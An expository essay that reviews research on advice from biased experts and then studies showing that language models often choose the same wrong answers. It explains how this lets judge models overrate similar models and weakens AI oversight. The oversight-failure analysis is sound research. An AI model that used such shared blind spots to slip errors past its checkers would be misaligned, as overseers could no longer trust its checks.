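
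In *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, Battaglini (2004) finds that experts with noisy evidence never fully reveal what they know when the decision is a matter of degree, such as a budget. The decision maker wants to combine many experts' signals to average out the noise, but doing so makes each expert somewhat less truthful. The resulting loss shrinks to zero as the signals become more precise. It also shrinks to zero as the number of experts grows, even if each signal is very noisy and all the experts have large, similar biases.

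Gerardi, McLean and Postlewaite get a related result in *Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, where the decision maker can commit to how the reports will be used. Each expert in a large group has so little influence on the decision that distorting it slightly is enough to make honest reporting worthwhile.

These results are encouraging for a minister with many like-biased advisers, but they require the advisers' errors to be independent, as Valsecchi notes they are in Battaglini's model. If a thousand advisers all use the same faulty forecast, even honest reports will repeat its error.

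### Advisers who might be partisans

In Lahr and Winkelmann's *Fake Experts* (2019), the minister no longer knows which way each adviser leans. Most share her aims, but a few are partisans who want one particular decision whatever the evidence, and she cannot tell which are which.

A minister consults advisers on a yes-or-no question. Each has some evidence, and some have much stronger evidence than others. If none of them is partisan, they all state their true confidence, and the minister gives more weight to the more confident. A partisan will exploit this by claiming to be as confident as the best-informed honest adviser, so the minister has to limit the weight she gives to confident claims. Lahr and Winkelmann show that in the best equilibrium, honest advisers still tell the truth, partisans imitate the most confident of them, and the minister treats any stated confidence above a certain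 level as if it were at that level.

In one of their examples, both answers are equally likely at first. Of the honest advisers, 80% have weak evidence, which makes them 65% confident in one of the answers. Another 15% are 80% confident, and the remaining 5% are 95% confident. The partisans are split evenly between the two sides. The limits in the table follow from Lahr and Winkelmann's formula.

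| Share of partisans | A claim of 65% counts as | A claim of 80% counts as | A claim of 95% counts as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| 1% | 65% | 80% | 87% |
| 5% | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| 25% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

Without partisans, one adviser who is 95% confident outweighs four who are 65% confident in the opposite answer. When a quarter of the advisers are partisans, all claims carry the same weight, so the minister can only count the advisers on each side. Lahr and Winkelmann see this as a reason committees vote.

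Because she doesn't know who the partisans are, she also discounts the best evidence from honest advisers. If she knew, she could ignore the partisans and lose only their evidence. The damage is greatest for specialists. A specialist might be certain of the answer 20% of the time and know nothing otherwise, while another adviser is always 60% confident. Each would pick the right answer 60% of the time, but the specialist is more useful if she trusts him, because she learns when he is certain. If a quarter of such specialists were partisans, she could be only 69% confident in an answer that one of them claimed was certain.

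### Competition to admit a bias

The minister could ask her advisers about their biases before they study the programme. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), a preliminary paper, presents a model in which each expert has a small or a large bias and first declares which. The decision maker then hires one expert, who learns the state and advises her.

A single expert does not truthfully declare his bias in any equilibrium where his advice is useful. An expert with a large bias would like to pass for one with a small bias, because the decision maker would then trust him more. She could reward him for admitting a large bias by letting him give more detailed advice, but any reward large enough to persuade him would also tempt an expert with a small bias to claim a large one.

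With two experts, she can use her choice of whom to hire to get them to reveal their biases. In one equilibrium, if both declare the same bias, she picks one at random and gets the most informative advice that this bias allows. If their declarations differ, she hires the one who declares the larger bias and ignores his advice. Admitting a large bias therefore always improves an expert's chance of being hired. The model assumes that experts with a large bias lose more by being passed over, so they admit it. An expert with a small bias gains nothing from being hired and ignored, so he is honest as long as the other expert probably has a small bias too.

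This equilibrium wastes the advice whenever the declarations differ. Bhattacharjee and colleagues improve on it by letting the decision maker commit to a public lottery over whom to hire. In their example, the biases are 0.072 and 0.2, or about 9 million and 24 million in the minister's money. When the declarations differ, she hires the more biased expert with 65% probability and listens to whichever one she hires. This leaves her better off than if she had not asked about bias, but the example works only when between 6.8% and 9.2% of experts have the large bias. Competition can therefore lead experts to reveal their biases, but the decision maker may have to set the terms carefully.

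*Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases* (Karakoç, 2022) studies two partially informed experts who may be moderately or extremely biased. In this model, a decision maker who is worried enough about extreme bias may do better by consulting only one expert.

In *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, Thordal-Le Quement considers a decision maker who pays for opinions one at a time and can stop whenever she likes. Some experts are unbiased, and others want the highest possible action. A biased expert imitates an unbiased one to discourage her from asking anyone else. The more widely she consults, the less each expert tells her, and she can be worse off when more experts are available or when consulting them becomes cheaper.

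### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

Someone who wants to check an AI system's answer can easily ask another system. The value of the check depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong, using data from two public leaderboards.

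| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | If wrong answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

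These percentages are not values of ρ, so they can't be used in Clemen and Winkler's formula. They don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same questions. Agreeing more often than random choice would predict also doesn't prove that the models are dependent, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might choose the same one. But the cause of the agreement hardly matters to someone using one model to check another, because the check will miss the error whenever both models choose the same wrong answer.

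Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank applicants and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

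### One model marking another's work

Suppose a judge model is right on 80% of questions and a candidate model on 60%, and the judge gets right every question that the candidate gets right. Both are then wrong on 20% of the questions. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge will mark another 12% of the candidate's answers as correct, for a score of 72%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on the leaderboards, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or with the same architecture. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

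Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so Goel and colleagues measured similarity by the agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

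For example, two independent models that are each right on 60% of four-option questions should agree about 41% of the time, because they would both be right 36% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 5% of the time. If they actually agree 70% of the time, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

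Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-form answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because the better models were also more like the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and it remained significant for all nine judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

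Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger models improved most on tasks where they and the weaker models had made different mistakes. This result and the one about judges are correlations. To establish cause, someone would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

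### What makes two models independent

Choosing a model from another developer reduces shared mistakes only a little. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable models from different companies. On HELM the difference was 2 points, and for ratings of job applicants it was not significant. Sharing a base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with this information. These effects are small compared with the average agreement of 42% and 60%.

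More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one only with models of similar ability from other companies. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's models share even more of their errors, but confirming that would require testing newer models.

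Neither paper isolates the effect of training data. Shared data would be a natural explanation for shared mistakes, but these studies don't show how well a developer could avoid them by training a checker on different material. Goel and colleagues offer two clues about other causes. The trend was stronger among models that developers had further trained to follow instructions, and a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to make models more diverse.

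The evidence on assigned roles is thinner. Wu and colleagues (2024), cited by Kim and colleagues, studied how much a single model's answers vary when it repeats a task such as writing code. Changing the prompt or the setting that controls randomness did not fix the lack of variety. Tests by Collina and colleagues suggested that copies of one model with different prompts can differ usefully and still share some errors. Telling two copies to defend opposite answers makes them disagree, but it gives neither copy knowledge that the other lacks.

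A check can still be useful without much independence. In the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics that ran on the same model as the proposer still helped some judges. A model that has failed to solve a problem may still find a fault in a finished solution, because the two tasks are different. But a critic with the same blind spots as the judge could not correct the judge's mistakes.

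More accurate models can also be worth using even if they share errors. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones.

Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and candidate on questions with known answers before relying on the judge's scores. This measures the dependence between them directly, whatever its cause. Such testing is hardest where people cannot establish the right answers themselves. Goel and colleagues expect people to rely more on AI judges as models' mistakes become harder to find.
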